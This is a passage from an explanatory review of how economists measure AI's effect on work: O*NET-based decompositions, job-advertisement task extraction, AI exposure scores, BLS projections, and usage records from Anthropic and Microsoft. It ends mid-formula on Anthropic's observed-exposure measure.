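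Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, used O\*NET to compare occupations over time, although it was not designed for this. They kept only the four questionnaires that workers had consistently answered since 2003, which excluded the skill ratings, where analysts had replaced workers as raters. They then compared answers from 2003–2008 with those from 2013–2018, adjusted to represent 2005 and 2015. The comparison covered 371 occupations with about 60 percent of US employment.

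Their formula weights both parts by 2005 values and leaves a remainder, called the interaction. In the example of sales staff and clerks, it would give 0.06 within, 0.06 between and −0.01 for the interaction. The between part in this version is exactly what a researcher would find with a database frozen in 2005. Some of their results, in percentage points of the workforce, are:

| Share of workers reporting a high level of | Total change | Within | Between | Interaction |
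|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a group or team | +5.6 | +5.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Public speaking | +4.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Freedom to make decisions | −4.7 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Automation of the job | −3.1 | −2.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Repetitive motions | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

The parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding. The share of workers who reported a lot of freedom to make decisions fell by nearly five percentage points, but a researcher using a frozen database would have concluded that workers had gained a little freedom. The within-occupation part was larger than the between-occupation part for 222 of the 244 questions that Freeman and colleagues examined. They cite a similar result for 15 European countries between 1995 and 2015, where changes within occupations dominated for seven of eight features of work.

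The questions stayed the same, so a change of questionnaire cannot explain these results. Chance could explain the smallest ones, such as the rise in repetitive motions. O\*NET usually had answers from 20 to 40 workers per occupation, or roughly 11,000 people at each date, so even if every occupation counted equally, a change of less than about one percentage point could easily be chance. The rise in teamwork was larger than that, but people may have come to use words like "team" more loosely, and the study can't separate that from a change in work.

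The direction of change can also depend on how the ratings are summarized. The share of workers who reported highly unstructured work fell by 0.8 percentage points, but when Freeman and colleagues used average ratings in their appendix, unstructured work rose by 0.01 on a five-point scale.

The within part accounted for most of the change partly because employment shifted so little between occupations. Only about 8 percent of workers would have had to change occupation to turn the 2005 distribution into that of 2015. How automated an occupation was in 2005 explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its employment share changed. If AI cut employment sharply in some occupations, the between part could become much larger. The study also doesn't show that technology caused the changes within occupations, and it lists education, management practices and competition as other possible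 causes.

### Proficiency and AI from 2011 to 2025

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) extend the question to the period of language models in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*. They used O\*NET's ratings of about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge. For each occupation, they multiplied the required level of each one by its importance and calculated how the product changed between 2011 and 2025. They then tested whether these changes were related to AI's progress in each capability, measured by benchmark scores or by the number of publications.

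Within an occupation, requirements rose more for the capabilities in which AI had advanced most. An increase of 0.25 in exposure to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with an extra 0.5 points of required proficiency by the benchmark measure. But between occupations, the same increase in an occupation's exposure went with a fall of about 3.5 points in its total requirements, or 6.5 points by the publication measure. Cantarella and colleagues interpret this as specialization, with jobs demanding more of a few capabilities and less overall.

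The dates of the ratings are a serious problem for this interpretation. Where O\*NET had no new rating for 2025, the researchers used the latest earlier one, and where it had none for 2011, they used the next available year. They excluded only occupations last updated before 2013. A change labeled "2011–2025" may therefore have ended years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the benchmark scores cover only 2023 to 2025. For occupations where this happened, the model relates progress in AI to earlier changes in work.

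The results also depend on how the researchers combine the ratings. When they used levels without importance, the benchmark effect fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and was barely distinguishable from zero, and the publication effect disappeared. They suggest this is because AI mainly affects the capabilities that matter most in a job. But importance could also create part of the relationship, because it enters the measures of both requirements and exposure. Against this, the main result held when they based exposure on importance ratings from before the recent advances in AI.

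Analysts, not workers, rate skills and abilities, and the ratings may also have fallen because the analysts became stricter. That would produce the pattern in the data, where ratings fell for most capabilities and in all four broad groups of occupations. If the analysts became equally strict about all capabilities, comparisons between capabilities within an occupation would not be affected. The finding about total requirements would still be affected, so it is weaker than those comparisons.

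### How much time does each task take?

The formula also needs a meaningful unit for T. Hours of work would be best, but O\*NET doesn't collect them. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates shares of time from O\*NET data on whether workers do a task and, if so, how often.

They convert each answer into a number of occurrences per year. "Daily" becomes 260, "more than weekly" 104 and "hourly or more" 2,080, while workers who never do the task count as zero. They average these numbers over the workers in an occupation, then divide each task's average by the total for all the occupation's tasks. The result is the share of working time spent on each task, if every task takes equally long each time.

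A simplified calculation for the five leading paralegal tasks converts the frequency of each task into a share of their total occurrences. In O\*NET's 2022 release, paralegals prepared affidavits and correspondence several times a day (780 times a year), prepared legal documents daily (260), met clients and other professionals more than once a week (104), investigated cases more than once a month (24) and prepared for trial more than once a year (4). Of these 1,172 yearly occurrences, affidavits and correspondence account for 67 percent, legal documents for 22 percent and trial preparation for 0.3 percent.

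But preparing for a trial takes much longer than writing a letter. If preparation takes 20 times as long as each other task, its share rises from 0.3 to 6.4 percent. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare, long tasks, and they tested other assumptions about duration.

This assumption is a particular problem for studies of AI, because the method can't detect the time AI saves on a task unless people also do the task more or less often. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to prepare a legal document, and paralegals still prepare documents daily. If every task took the same amount of time before, the true share of time spent preparing documents falls from 22 to about 12 percent, but the estimate stays at 22.

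The method is more useful for describing jobs at one date. Bouquet and Sheffi applied it to about 12,500 tasks and found that the top three tasks take up about 31 percent of work in an average occupation, although the median occupation has 19 tasks. Counting all tasks equally would misrepresent many jobs. Their estimates also predict wages. More specialized occupations pay more, a pattern that other ways of weighting tasks did not show. This suggests the estimates capture something real about jobs, but it does not confirm that the estimated hours are accurate.

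### Turning 155 million advertisements into tasks

Online job advertisements could supply what O\*NET lacks, because employers write new ones every day. The main difficulty is turning their text into comparable data. Meisenbacher and colleagues built free software to do this and ran it on 155 million advertisements from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a nonprofit partnership between an employers' association and state workforce agencies. The resulting monthly data cover 2015 to 2025.

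One program uses a small language model to identify sentences that describe tasks. A second model converts each of these sentences and each O\*NET task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program matches each sentence to the closest statement. For example, "Draft motions for attorney review" should match the O\*NET statement about preparing legal documents. The program discards matches with a similarity score below 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, which removes about 60 percent of them.

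The strict threshold reduces errors but misses many tasks. In a check by hand, 7 of 165 matches above the threshold were wrong, compared with 65 of 90 below it. A larger check, with three language models as judges, was less favorable. The researchers estimate that 85 percent of the matches they keep are correct and that they find 56 percent of the tasks in the text.

Some errors are easy to recognize. For example, "Interview and hire applicants" is among the tasks most often found in firefighter advertisements, probably because the text describes the interview that candidates must attend. Only one of the top 15 tasks from these advertisements is also in O\*NET's top 15. The top task in O\*NET is rescuing people from burning buildings, while the most common one in the advertisements is the vague "Participate in firefighting efforts".

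Assigning advertisements to occupations is less accurate than finding tasks in them. The program relies on job titles, and O\*NET lists "data analyst" under nine different occupations. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the program on titles and codes that employers had filed when applying to hire foreign workers. It chose the same detailed occupation as the employer in 47 percent of cases and the same broad group in 72 percent. Employers often use several codes for one title, so no program could match them all. Still, if a program assigns a growing number of data scientists' advertisements to "software developers", the tasks of software developers will seem to change even if no one's work has changed.

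The matching also limits what researchers can discover, because the program uses O\*NET's fixed list of tasks and either matches a new task to an older one or discards it.

### Duplicates, gaps and vacancies that do not exist

Many economists use advertisements collected by Lightcast, a company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies. Its methods are trade secrets, so outsiders have few ways to check them. Meisenbacher and colleagues know of only one independent comparison with NLx, which a University of Virginia team published in 2019. For the same region and period, it found:

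| | NLx | Lightcast |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, with NLx set at 100 | 100 | 124 |
| Duplicates | 6% | 29% |
| Advertisements with a broad occupation | 82.7% | 96.6% |

Without the duplicates, Lightcast would have about 88 advertisements for every 94 in NLx, so Lightcast may have contained fewer distinct advertisements despite being the larger collection. The regional pattern of advertisements was almost the same in both sources, with a correlation of 0.996. Duplicates therefore matter less for comparing regions than for counting jobs. Both companies and methods have changed since 2019, so these figures may be out of date.

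Missing information is common in both sources. The Virginia report put the accuracy of Lightcast's education, experience and occupation fields below 80 percent. About 36 percent of Lightcast's advertisements lacked an employer's name, and only 7 percent gave a salary. In NLx's own fields, the employer's name is missing for 39 percent of advertisements, but the new programs recover nearly all of these names from the text of advertisements after 2018.

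Gaps in the data distort results most when they change over time. Between 10 and 13 percent of NLx advertisements gave a wage in the text before 2022, and almost 40 percent did by May 2025, largely because states such as Colorado began requiring employers to state pay. A researcher who compares advertised wages across those years is also comparing different sets of employers.

Online job advertisements overrepresent large firms and highly educated workers. *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix* (Renski, 2023) points out that most major job boards charge employers, which probably keeps some low-wage jobs off them. One advertisement may also stand for several vacancies, or for none if the employer is only collecting résumés for possible future openings.

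Even a complete collection of job advertisements would describe only the jobs that employers are trying to fill. If some law firms stop hiring paralegals because attorneys use AI for research, those firms disappear from the data on paralegals. The remaining advertisements come from firms that still want paralegals for research, so the occupation may look unchanged.

### Marketing or evidence?

The most basic objection is that employers write advertisements to attract applicants, not to describe jobs accurately. Renski notes that employers often keep the text vague to avoid deterring applicants, and that a personnel department may be wrong about what the firm's workers do. Advertisements tend to be vague about skills such as communication and precise about software, so they will record the arrival of a new program more reliably than a shift from writing drafts to judging them.

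AI has made this problem worse. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that advertisements became much easier to read in the months after November 2022, and they suggest that recruiters had started to write them with language models. The text changed just when researchers began to look for AI's effects on work. If a language model writes neat lists of duties that resemble O\*NET's statements, the matching program may find more tasks in an advertisement even though the job is the same.

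One of their results shows how hard it can be to tell a change in work from a change in wording. Between 2015 and 2025, the task "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" grew from 0.6 to 6.0 percent of the matched tasks they compared. Among software developers, it went from outside the top ten to 44 percent of all top-ten tasks. The frequency of similar statements about assigning work to "staff" or "employees" hardly changed. Firms may have reorganized work into projects, or employers may just have come to prefer the word "project". The researchers say the result needs further investigation.

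Defenders of job advertisements can argue that their timeliness makes up for a good deal of error. Official short-term forecasts of employment by occupation often appear one or two years late, according to Renski, while data from advertisements arrive continuously. The content of advertisements also changes with known events, which suggests that it consists of more than marketing phrases. During the pandemic, advertisements for cooks put more emphasis on sanitation and on scheduling employees, as one would expect from health rules and labor shortages. Advertisements for computer research scientists increasingly mentioned machine learning over the decade.

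Advertisements also show differences within an occupation that O\*NET's national averages do not. Renski proposes using them to describe how the same occupation differs between regions, especially where the work is specialized. They could also show whether some law firms still ask paralegals to do research while others have stopped, or whether small firms ask for different skills than large ones. But results for small groups are noisy, and Renski regards advertisements as a supplement to existing data.

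Advertisements would be more convincing evidence of change if researchers tested them against workers' reports of change. Atalay and colleagues showed that their newspaper data rank occupations much as O\*NET does, but a good ranking is not evidence that a source can detect change, and this applies to O\*NET too. A better test would check, for occupations that O\*NET surveyed twice between 2015 and 2025, whether the tasks that became more common in advertisements were also the ones that more workers said they did. For paralegals, such a test could show whether a rise in advertisements that mention reviewing documents reflects a change in the work or only in how employers describe it.

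## Do exposure scores show which work AI will replace?

Surveys and job advertisements describe existing work, so researchers estimate how AI might change that work by comparing it with what the technology can do. In the best-known early estimate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation in 2013. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9 percent.

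### How 47 percent became 9 percent

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. According to *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a program on these labels and O\*NET's occupation descriptions, and used it to estimate the risk for the rest. They counted everyone in an occupation as at high risk if its probability of automation was above 70 percent.

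Arntz and colleagues started from the same probabilities but estimated a separate risk for each worker, using the tasks people reported in the OECD's survey of adult skills. Many workers in supposedly automatable occupations said they worked in teams or dealt with customers in person, which lowered their estimated risk.

Suppose an occupation consists of 100 clerks and has a 75 percent probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high-risk, because 75 percent is above its 70 percent threshold. But if 25 of the clerks only enter data and have a risk of 96 percent, while the other 75 also advise customers and have a risk of 68 percent, the average is still 75 percent but only 25 clerks are above the threshold. The two teams could therefore reach very different totals even if they agree about what machines can do.

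### The record of earlier forecasts

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the large job losses many people feared from the AI of the 2010s have not happened. This doesn't strictly refute Frey and Osborne, who estimated what machines could do within perhaps two decades, not what employers would choose to do. Some of their ratings still look reasonable. They gave data entry keyers a 99 percent chance of automation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that employment of these workers will fall by 26 percent by 2035, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Other ratings now look wrong. Frey and Osborne expected creative work to resist automation, but AI now writes text and makes images.

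Forecasts about offshoring had a similar problem. In the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of US jobs could move abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing well, according to a paper by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic also reports that the government's occupational forecasts were right about direction but added little to what extending past trends in a straight line would have predicted.

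*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes two of those forecasts. The bureau expected digital cameras to reduce the number of photographic process workers by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. The number fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, when many people expected self-driving trucks, the bureau did not change its projection for truck drivers, and their number grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The bureau chose these examples itself, so they are weak evidence of its usual accuracy. But the first shows that forecasters can be right about a technology and far off about how many jobs it will eliminate.

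### From tasks to a score

Most researchers who study language models rate tasks rather than whole occupations. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) describe the method in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, a review for the O\*NET program.

Raters put a task in group E1 if they judge that a language model alone would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They put it in E2 if the model would need additional software, such as a connection to a firm's records, to save that much time. All other tasks go in E0. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, rated more than 19,000 tasks, and people rated a smaller set of tasks along with O\*NET's broader work activities.

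The researchers then convert the groups into numbers and average them over each occupation's tasks. They calculate three scores, which differ only in how they treat E2:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks in those groups. Some papers, including *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), write the third score as γ. For a hypothetical job with four equally weighted tasks, the calculation looks like this:

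| Task | Group | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize documents | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft letters | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search the firm's own case files | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interview witnesses in person | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.625** | **0.75** |

β also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues count O\*NET's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones. If interviewing witnesses were supplemental and the other three tasks were core, β would rise to 0.71. If a researcher weighted tasks by time, and interviews took half the week, β would fall to 0.42.

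*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses these ratings and reports average scores from 0.069 for construction and extraction occupations to 0.741 for computer and mathematical ones. The paper interprets the score as the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed. This is only approximately right because an E2 task gets half a point, a compromise between counting it and ignoring it. A job with four equal tasks can therefore score 0.625, even though no combination of those tasks makes up 62.5 percent of the job.

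This compromise has a large effect on the totals. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using GPT-4's original task ratings and changing only the weight given to E2 tasks. They found 5.5 million workers (about 4 percent of those covered) if E2 tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million (about 28 percent) if they count for half, and 74.1 million (about 57 percent) if they count in full.

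Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight E2 tasks should get, because the weight depends on how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the weight in *Nine Raters, One Index*, a study of British workers. They had nine AI models rate tasks and compared the ratings with whether workers said they used AI. In eight of the nine sets of ratings, tool-dependent (E2) exposure had on average about a third of the effect of direct exposure, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a half. The estimates also reflect AI use in 2023 and 2024, when less of the additional software existed.

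### The same score for a shrinking job and a growing one

Suppose two occupations each employ 100 people, who divide their time equally among the four tasks in the table. Both occupations have the same β, 0.625. AI halves the time that summarizing and drafting take, and nobody has yet built the software for the third task, so 75 people can now do the work that 100 did. In the first occupation, customers buy no more than before, and employment falls to 75. In the second, lower prices lead customers to buy 50 percent more, and employment rises to about 113.

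The task ratings also combine replacement with augmentation. A task counts as fully exposed, with a score of 1, whether AI does all of it or helps a person do it in half the time.

The bureau's official projections also differ for two occupations in its highest category of AI exposure, customer service representatives and web developers. TechInformed reports that the bureau projects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent by 2035, a loss of 141,800 jobs, and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent over the same period. These projections may be wrong, but the bureau's economists evidently did not think that exposure alone determined whether employment would rise or fall.

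### Scores based on abilities and patents

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from human abilities instead of tasks. They chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling, and asked online workers whether each application was related to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. They added up the answers to get an exposure value for each ability. An occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by how important and prevalent each ability is in that occupation.

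Like O\*NET's skill ratings, these scores make occupations easy to compare but hide differences between tasks. A paralegal needs oral comprehension both to transcribe a recording and to interview a nervous witness, and AI is much better suited to transcribing. Felten and colleagues say they are "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor".

Michael Webb used patents to score how exposed tasks are to AI. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task statements. A task scores higher the more often its pairs appear in the patents. The method relies on what inventors have developed rather than on opinions about AI, but matching word pairs can miss the meaning of a task. A patent also doesn't show that any employer uses the invention.

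Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the resulting rankings and calculated how each score correlates with wages:

| Score | Starting point | Two of the five most exposed occupations | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Data entry keyers, telemarketers | −0.56 |
| Webb | AI patents | Astronomers, wastewater plant operators | 0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Genetic counselors, actuaries | 0.54 |
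| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Translators, writers | 0.42 |

A policymaker who relied on Frey and Osborne's scores would direct help mainly to low-paid workers, while one who relied on Felten's would direct it to well-paid workers. Part of this difference reflects a real change in technology, because Frey and Osborne rated an earlier generation of it.

Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to separate work that AI augments from work it replaces. Their complementarity index uses O\*NET's data on working conditions to identify high-stakes work that people are unlikely to let AI do unsupervised, such as flying an aircraft. The consulting firm PwC combined this index with Felten's score. Among the more exposed half of occupations, it classified those with a complementarity above 0.5 as augmented and those below as automated.

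With such a cutoff, two nearly identical occupations can get opposite labels. The index is also based on an assumption about how employers will behave, not on a record of what they did. In a law firm, for example, mistakes in contracts are costly, so someone has to check what AI writes. If attorneys do the checking, AI can still replace the paralegals who used to draft the contracts.

### How far the scores agree

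Scores designed for the same technology mostly agree on which occupations are more exposed than others. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, found a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's score and Eloundou's GPT-4 score, or 0.85 when it compared only the rankings. Henseke and colleagues compared their own index with a range of others and found these rank correlations:

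| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores designed for generative AI | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.21 |
| Webb's robot score | −0.47 |
| Frey and Osborne's probability | −0.58 |

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports the same pattern. Its scores correlate highly with Eloundou's and negatively with three older measures. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that exposure to robots correlates negatively with exposure to language models. A study that doesn't specify which technology it means by "AI exposure" could therefore be ranking occupations in almost the opposite order from another study.

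The choice of exposure score matters for predicting unemployment. Frank and colleagues (2025) compared a decade of exposure scores and found that many were weakly or even negatively correlated. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five frameworks explained 29.8 percent of its variation between occupations. This result doesn't show which part of the risk comes from AI, since the scores also reflect other features of jobs.

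Two exposure scores could agree closely because both distinguish desk jobs from other work, even if neither accurately shows which desk jobs AI will change. Scores for language models are all high for office work that involves a lot of reading and writing, which is also easy to do from home. Across British occupations, Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between exposure and the share of people who mainly work from home.

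Exposure scores can also rank jobs similarly but differ widely in level. Henseke and colleagues gave nine AI models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The correlation between any two models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model. When the researchers raised the required time saving from a quarter to half of the time a task takes, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, while the ranking hardly changed.

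Michelle Yin and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied Eloundou's original instructions using three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, as Lund and colleagues report. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. A claim such as "a third of jobs are highly exposed" is therefore much less reliable than one such as "translators are more exposed than roofers."

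Exposure scores predict where people use AI. Henseke and colleagues report that in the first half of 2024, about 47 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of British jobs used AI software, compared with 7 percent in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for differences such as age and education. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the US policy institute Equitable Growth, therefore seems too harsh in calling the scores conjecture, not measurement. But the scores don't show whether a worker who uses AI is getting help or training colleagues to do without an assistant.

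### What scores from 2023 leave out

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by their exposure to the language models of early 2023. Current systems can browse the web, use software and carry out multi-step work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) warns that the validity of exposure scores "decays rapidly" because of such changes.

Suppose a newer AI system can search the firm's files without additional software. In the hypothetical job with four tasks, the third task then moves from E2 to E1, so α rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and β from 0.625 to 0.75. ζ stays at 0.75 because the task already counted in full. A researcher who still uses the 2023 scores would understate what AI can now do directly.

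Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate O\*NET's tasks again for exposure to a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software with the worker's permission. Paralegals' exposure rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts' from 0.50 to 0.89. In 2023, GPT-4 had rated 13.5 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and six of the seven models now rated a higher share that way.

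However, the average across occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.245. The new models gave much less credit for software that does not exist yet. They also had to identify which part of a task takes the most time, so a task that consists mainly of examining a patient got a low rating even if AI could write up the notes. The score for pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. The researchers also weighted the models to match records of what people use Claude for, which lowered the average from 0.297 to 0.245.

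So the 2023 scores understate what AI can do with documents and probably overstate its role in work with patients. Some of the new ratings are also questionable. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, although their main job is to record what people say and AI transcribes speech well.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues emphasize another limitation, which updating the ratings would not remove. The scores describe tasks as people do them now, but a new technology can make a task unnecessary. If courts scheduled depositions automatically, nobody would have to phone witnesses to arrange them. A rating of how well AI makes phone calls would not show how this change affected the paralegals who used to make those calls.

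### What the O\*NET review criticized

In their June 2026 review, Putka and colleagues examined 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O\*NET. Scores from those 16 studies are therefore less independent than they look, because they share O\*NET's national averages and outdated ratings. The reviewers, one of whom works for the center that runs O\*NET, pay little attention to this risk and call O\*NET a "gold-standard" source. Their criticisms of how researchers use the data are more convincing.

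A paralegal rating their own job's exposure to AI knows what the work involves but may not know what current AI can do, and an AI researcher may have the opposite problem. Averaging their ratings cancels out individual mistakes but not gaps in knowledge that all the raters share. Putka and colleagues suggest using several language models instead, since a model can draw on information about both the job and AI. But models trained on the same texts may also share mistakes, and Henseke and colleagues point out that comparing nine models cannot reveal an error that all nine make.

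Putka and colleagues also object that most studies treat a job as the sum of its tasks. Suppose a paralegal spends ten hours drafting a contract and two hours checking it. AI cuts the drafting to five hours, but the paralegal no longer knows the text as well, so checking takes five hours. Drafting meets the 50 percent threshold and counts as fully exposed, but the total time falls by only 17 percent, from twelve hours to ten. Economists have begun to model such links between tasks, but the standard scores leave them out.

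Eloundou and colleagues themselves wrote that if tasks do not represent most of the work in an occupation, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The reviewers add that task lists omit much of what makes someone good at a job, such as helping colleagues or keeping a team working well. They expect AI to affect this part of work less, which would mean existing scores exaggerate how much of a job AI can do. This is plausible, but they do not test it. They propose 16 new indices for O\*NET, most of them in pairs, with one index rating automation and the other augmentation.

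### The official exposure categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five scores into its August 2026 exposure categories. Three of them, Felten's, Eloundou's and one by Eisfeldt and colleagues, estimate what AI could do. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and a score based on Microsoft's Copilot, use records of what people do with Claude and Copilot.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics converts each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. For each occupation, it takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two based on usage. A clustering program then uses these two medians to sort 831 occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. The very high category contains 206 occupations.

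Using ranks avoids the disagreement about levels, and a median limits the influence of one unusual score. But the five sources are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied Eloundou's method with an older model, GPT-3.5, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou's ratings indicate that AI could speed it up. A mistake in Eloundou's method could therefore affect three of the five sources. The bureau also had to estimate 211 missing scores, which affected 75 occupations.

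Because the categories are relative, they cannot show whether AI's overall reach is growing. If a new system doubled every occupation's score, the ranks, and therefore the categories, would stay the same. An occupation labeled "low" may still be changing a great deal, but less than others. The bureau warns that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and are not forecasts of employment, wages or adoption.

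The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by extending historical trends for about 800 occupations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Its economists adjust these trends only where they find convincing evidence of a change, and they weigh exposure to AI against demand case by case. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* describes the projections for 2023 to 2033. The economists expected AI to affect paralegals more than any other legal occupation, and projected that paralegal employment would grow by 1.2 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for lawyers. They projected that employment of claims adjusters would fall by 4.4 percent, because AI can estimate damage from photographs. They projected growth of 17.9 percent for software developers, because they expected demand for software to outweigh the time AI saves.

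These judgments distinguish between occupations in a way that an exposure score cannot, but they depend on the bureau's assumption that technology will progress about as it has in the past. The bureau defends this assumption by noting that employers usually need time to work out how to use a new technology. The projections for 2023 to 2033 used information available in June 2024, before AI systems could do many of the longer programming tasks they do now. If AI has since reduced the work needed per program by more than demand for software has grown, the projection for developers will be too high. Nobody could have predicted this error from the developers' exposure score, because the score doesn't account for demand.

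## Can records of AI use separate assistance from replacement?

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, while records kept by the companies that run AI systems show what people ask those systems to do. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have published statistics from these records. Unlike exposure scores, the records can show whether a person handed over a whole task or worked through it with the AI, so researchers have used them to sort work into automated and augmented. However, a conversation with an AI system is only indirect evidence of what employers decide about staff.

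### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose a paralegal gives Claude the notes from a client meeting and asks for an affidavit. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, uses software to match each conversation to the O\*NET task statement closest in meaning, as Yin and Ogut (2026) explain in *Who Uses AI?*. The match here would probably be the paralegal task of preparing affidavits. Claude itself assigns other labels. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts to record each conversation's purpose, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded.

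*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic also sorts conversations into five patterns of interaction. Anthropic counts validation, learning and iteration as augmentation, because the user controls how Claude does the task. It counts the "directive" and "feedback loop" patterns as automation, because the user leaves the task largely or entirely to Claude. In Anthropic's examples, a request to translate a document is directive, and a request to edit an email, followed by a request to make it more casual, is a feedback loop.

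Very similar conversations can be put in opposite categories. If the paralegal reads the affidavit and asks Claude to shorten it, that is a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If she suggests a new opening and asks Claude to improve it, a classifier might call that iteration, which counts as augmentation. In both cases she has read the draft and decided what to change.

Anthropic's first study, from February 2025, covered millions of conversations with the consumer version of Claude. Anthropic matched 37.2 percent of them to computer and mathematical work, 10.3 percent to arts and media, and 9.3 percent to education, and found that 43 percent of the use was automated. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* uses a later sample of 1.9 million queries from one week in August 2025. About half came from the consumer version and half through Claude's API, which businesses use to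 connect Claude to their own software. About 40 percent of the consumer queries were automated, compared with 70 percent of the API queries.

For the whole sample, the figure is about 55 percent. An analyst could therefore describe the use of Claude as mostly augmentation or mostly automation, depending on whether they include business software. Even the 55 percent means little, because the sample has nearly equal numbers of queries from the two channels and Claude's actual traffic may have a different mix.

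In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft used roughly 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to score each occupation from 0 to 1 on how applicable AI is to its work. They classified the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If an office worker asks Copilot how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to give technical advice. The conversation augments the office worker, but it may also replace a call to the firm's computer support staff, which a single label of "augmentation" would hide.

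### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

Anthropic's report on usage in the spring of 2026 shows how much the form of an interaction depends on the product. When people produce a blog post or an article in ordinary chat or in Cowork, which is for longer office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works more independently and which people use mainly for programming, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. A writer who switches products could therefore move from augmentation to automation in the statistics while doing the same job.

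The pattern extends beyond blog posts. Anthropic rates the AI's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more there when producing the same kinds of output, and the rest because they produce different things. More capable models explain only part of the difference, since the average was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet.

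A rising share of automated use could thus mean that people have started to delegate work they used to do themselves, or only that they have moved to a product designed for delegation. Counting conversations has also become less informative. If each session counts once, one in which an agent may work for hours after a single prompt has the same weight as a request for a recipe. Anthropic changed its methods for the report partly because chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and the change makes comparisons with its earlier reports less reliable.

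### How observed exposure works

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic combined usage data with exposure scores in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Their measure, observed exposure, is meant to show which of the tasks that AI could speed up already see automated use at work. Their description amounts to this formula for an occupation's score:

C = Σ s × F × U × w

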